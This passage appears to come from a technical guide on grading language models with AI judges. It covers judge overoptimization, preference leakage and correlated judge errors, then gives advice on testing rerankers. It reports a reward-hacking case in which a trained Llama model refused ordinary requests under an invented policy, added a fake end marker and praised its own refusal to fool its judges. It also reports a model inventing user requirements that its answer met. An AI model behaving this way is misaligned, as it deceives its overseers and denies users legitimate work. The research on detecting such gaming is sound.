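Reinforcement learning can exploit a judge much further than selection can. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested what happens when a model is trained with one judge and graded by another. Their gold judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, rated about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller Qwen judges to predict those ratings. Some of the smaller judges gave a rating directly, while others reasoned first. The researchers then used each one to train chat models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, running reinforcement learning for up to 1,200 steps.

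The researchers graded the chat models on 1,000 held-out prompts with both the training judge and the gold judge. Under the training judges that gave ratings directly, most models eventually reached the maximum score of 9, but by the end the gold judge's scores for all of these models had fallen. Testing the models on new prompts with only the training judge would not have revealed this decline. Neither larger judges nor a penalty for moving away from the starting model prevented the decline, though larger judges delayed it.

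Some of the reasoning judges seemed to solve the problem, since the gold judge's scores rose too. The scores improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps, then rapidly. When the researchers read the answers, they found that Llama 3.1 8B had learned to fool both judges. When asked for 350 words on which habits to change to succeed, it refused, saying that a platform policy forbade writing essays. It then added a fake marker for the end of its response, a note praising the refusal as correct, and an invented policy that banned exactly what the user had asked for. The model used this strategy consistently in over 100 answers the researchers inspected.

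The same model scored 89.6% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compared its answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash. DeepSeek-R1 scored 89.2% and OpenAI's o3 scored 92.4%. On the benchmark's hard prompts, the model scored 39.1%. A second Llama model, trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. This second model added invented requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat them as part of the user's request.

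The gold judge's instructions already included rules against such tricks. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions several times to target this strategy, but the judge still failed to detect it.

Agreement between the training judge and the gold judge on ordinary answers did not predict the outcome. The table gives this agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's scores at the end |
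|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, direct rating | 87.8 | Low |
| Qwen3 14B, direct rating with the gold judge's criteria | 89.7 | Low |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning learned by trial and error | 86.0 | Low |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | High |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | High |

The gold judge rated models highly only when their training judges had copied its written reasoning. This is probably because those judges also copied its blind spots, so any trick that worked on them also worked on the gold judge. GPT-4.1 wasn't used in training, but it and gpt-oss-120b both come from OpenAI, so the Arena-Hard result doesn't show whether the trick would have worked on an unrelated judge.

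Best-of-16 would almost never produce answers like these, because an ordinary Llama model has almost no chance of arriving at such a policy. But repeated rounds of labelling and training could gradually move a small model toward it. Anyone who read 20 of that model's answers would notice a trick this obvious.

### How independent is a second judge?

Judges can share errors because they share a base model or training data, or because one learned from the other. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured a related problem, in which a judge favors models trained on its outputs. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained a separate copy of a small model on each model's answers. The three large models then judged the trained copies against one another.

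The leakage score measures how much more highly two judges rate their own students than the other judge does. Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a 62% win rate over Gemini's student, while Gemini gives GPT-4o's student 38%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 24% above it. The leakage score is the average of this percentage and the corresponding one for Gemini's student. The next table shows how the score varied with the relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers, for students based on Mistral 7B.

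| Relationship | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the training answers | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them, for the same prompts | 19.3% |
| The same, for different prompts | 22.3% |
| A model from the same series as the judge wrote them | 8.9% |
| A model from another series by the same company wrote them | 2.8% |

Changing the prompts did not reduce the leakage, which fits the argument that held-out prompts don't detect this kind of bias. The leakage score was only 5.2% for students trained with DPO on each large model's preferences between two answers, a more relevant figure for a researcher who uses a judge only to label pairs. However, leakage was greatest in the smallest students, which had 1 to 3 billion parameters, so a half-billion-parameter model might be affected more.

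By one student's account, the Stanford leaderboard relied on GPT-4's rankings, and GPT-4 had also labelled the preference pairs that the student used for the first round of DPO. The leaderboard was therefore independent of Nemotron-70B-Reward but not of that training data.

The judges were generally poor at recognizing their own students' answers, but a small classifier correctly identified which of three students wrote an answer 82.4% of the time. Much of the leakage came from style. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove stylistic habits, the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Asking the judge to be unbiased did not help.

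Judges from different companies can still share preferences. The leakage score measures how differently two judges rate the same students. Between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, it was −0.1% for Mistral students and 1.7% for Qwen students. Scores this close to zero don't prove that either judge is fair, because both could favor the same style.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found this kind of bias with a different method. Nine judges, without seeing the answer key, marked 39 models' free-text answers to difficult exam questions. The judges and models also answered the same questions in multiple-choice form, so that the researchers could measure how similar their mistakes were. Each judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own. With the models' accuracy held constant, the correlation between similarity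 and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and was generally weaker for larger judges. For example, Qwen 2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen 2.5 7B's answers correct but only 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen 2.5 7B scored 41%.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If the trend continues, a second judge from another company will be a less independent check. These are correlations, and the researchers did not test whether changing a model's similarity changes its marks.

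When a researcher compares one model's selected answers with its unselected ones, the grader's bias toward that model affects both sets of scores about equally, so the main concern is how similar the grader is to the selector. When the researcher compares two different models, the grader's similarity to each of them also matters.

A researcher can check how similar two judges' mistakes are with a simple measure that Goel and colleagues build on. Suppose each judge picks the better answer in 70% of human-labelled pairs. If their mistakes were independent, both would be right on 49% of pairs and both wrong on 9%, so they would agree on 58%. If they actually agree on 79%, the measure is

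(0.79 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.5

where 0 means independent mistakes and 1 means identical ones. Noisy human labels make this figure too high, because both judges count as wrong whenever a rater makes an unusual choice. Using several raters per pair or questions with known answers reduces the problem.

### Testing a reranker

The researcher should choose the grader before seeing any results and keep it out of every decision about the system. Using the grader to set n, choose a saved version of the model or discard a failed training run makes it part of the selection process.

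If Nemotron-70B-Reward selected the answers, the grader should have a different base model and different preference data, which rules out the 2025 successor. NVIDIA's Qwen-based judges have a different base model but probably share some of the preference data. The easiest choice is usually a prompted chat model from a company other than Meta or NVIDIA. If style may explain the gain, another model can rewrite both answers in a plain style before grading, although the rewriting may also correct mistakes.

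Some of the test prompts should have answers that a program can check, such as mathematics problems or instructions to use exactly three sentences. Results on these prompts don't depend on any judge's preferences, but they don't measure the quality of writing such as a letter of condolence.

The most important test is a blind human comparison, in random order, between the selected answer and a single answer from the same small model. Human raters will prefer the selected answer less often than the judge does. Suppose a judge with a within-prompt correlation of 0.4 picks the best of four answers. The judge prefers the selected answer 80% of the time, but a single rater would prefer it only about 58% of the time if raters agree with one another about as well as NVIDIA's annotators did. The researcher needs about 300 prompts for an 80% chance of a confidence interval that excludes 50%.

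A length-matched comparison shows whether the judge mainly selected longer answers. The small model writes a few extra answers that are left out of the selection, and the researcher compares the selected answer with the extra answer closest in length. If a 58% win rate falls to 51%, most of the gain came from length. That may still be a real gain if users value the extra detail, so both figures are worth reporting.

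The researcher should also report both judges' gains at each n. Because the judges score on different scales, the researcher should divide each gain by the standard deviation of that judge's scores among answers to the same prompt. If both judges score all 16 candidates for each prompt, the researcher can use the counting formula from the section on overoptimization to compute the gain at every n up to 16 without generating new answers.

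A widening gap between the two gains is normal. The third column of the table below shows the winner's-curse example with an independent grader, and the last column shows an invented case in which selection goes wrong. All gains are in points because both judges use the same scale here.

| Candidates | Selecting judge's gain | Independent grader's gain, normal case | Independent grader's gain, overoptimized case |
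|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 0.80 |

In the normal case, the grader's gain is always half the selecting judge's gain. In the other case, the ratio falls from 50% to 40% and then to 24%. A falling ratio suggests that the extra candidates are being chosen because of the selecting judge's errors. If the grader's gain itself falls, as it does here between 16 and 64 candidates, that is a reason to use fewer candidates. A steady ratio is less informative, because it could also mean that both judges make the same errors.

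### When reusing the judge is fair

The judge that produced a small reranker's training scores is the right grader for measuring how well the reranker copies it. In the blue-sky example, the four candidates' scores averaged −20.5 and the judge's pick, B, scored −17.5, a gain of 3.0 points. If the reranker picked D, which scored −19.0, it would gain 1.5 points, or 50% of the judge's gain. The average of this percentage over many prompts measures how much of the judge's gain the reranker keeps. Held-out prompts are useful because the reranker may have memorized its training scores.

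The original judge also provides a cheap early test of fine-tuning. If it doesn't score the new model's answers higher than the old model's, the new model hasn't learned to produce even what the judge rewards, and there is little reason to pay for human ratings.

The translation results suggest that replacing a strong judge with a weaker one just to have a different grader can also make the evaluation worse. Even though COMET had selected one system's translations, it ranked that system against others about as accurately as the alternative metrics did. With a few hundred human labels, a researcher can still use the selecting judge's scores in PPI++, but the labels must come from the reranked system's own outputs. Labels on unselected answers would miss the errors that selection makes more common.
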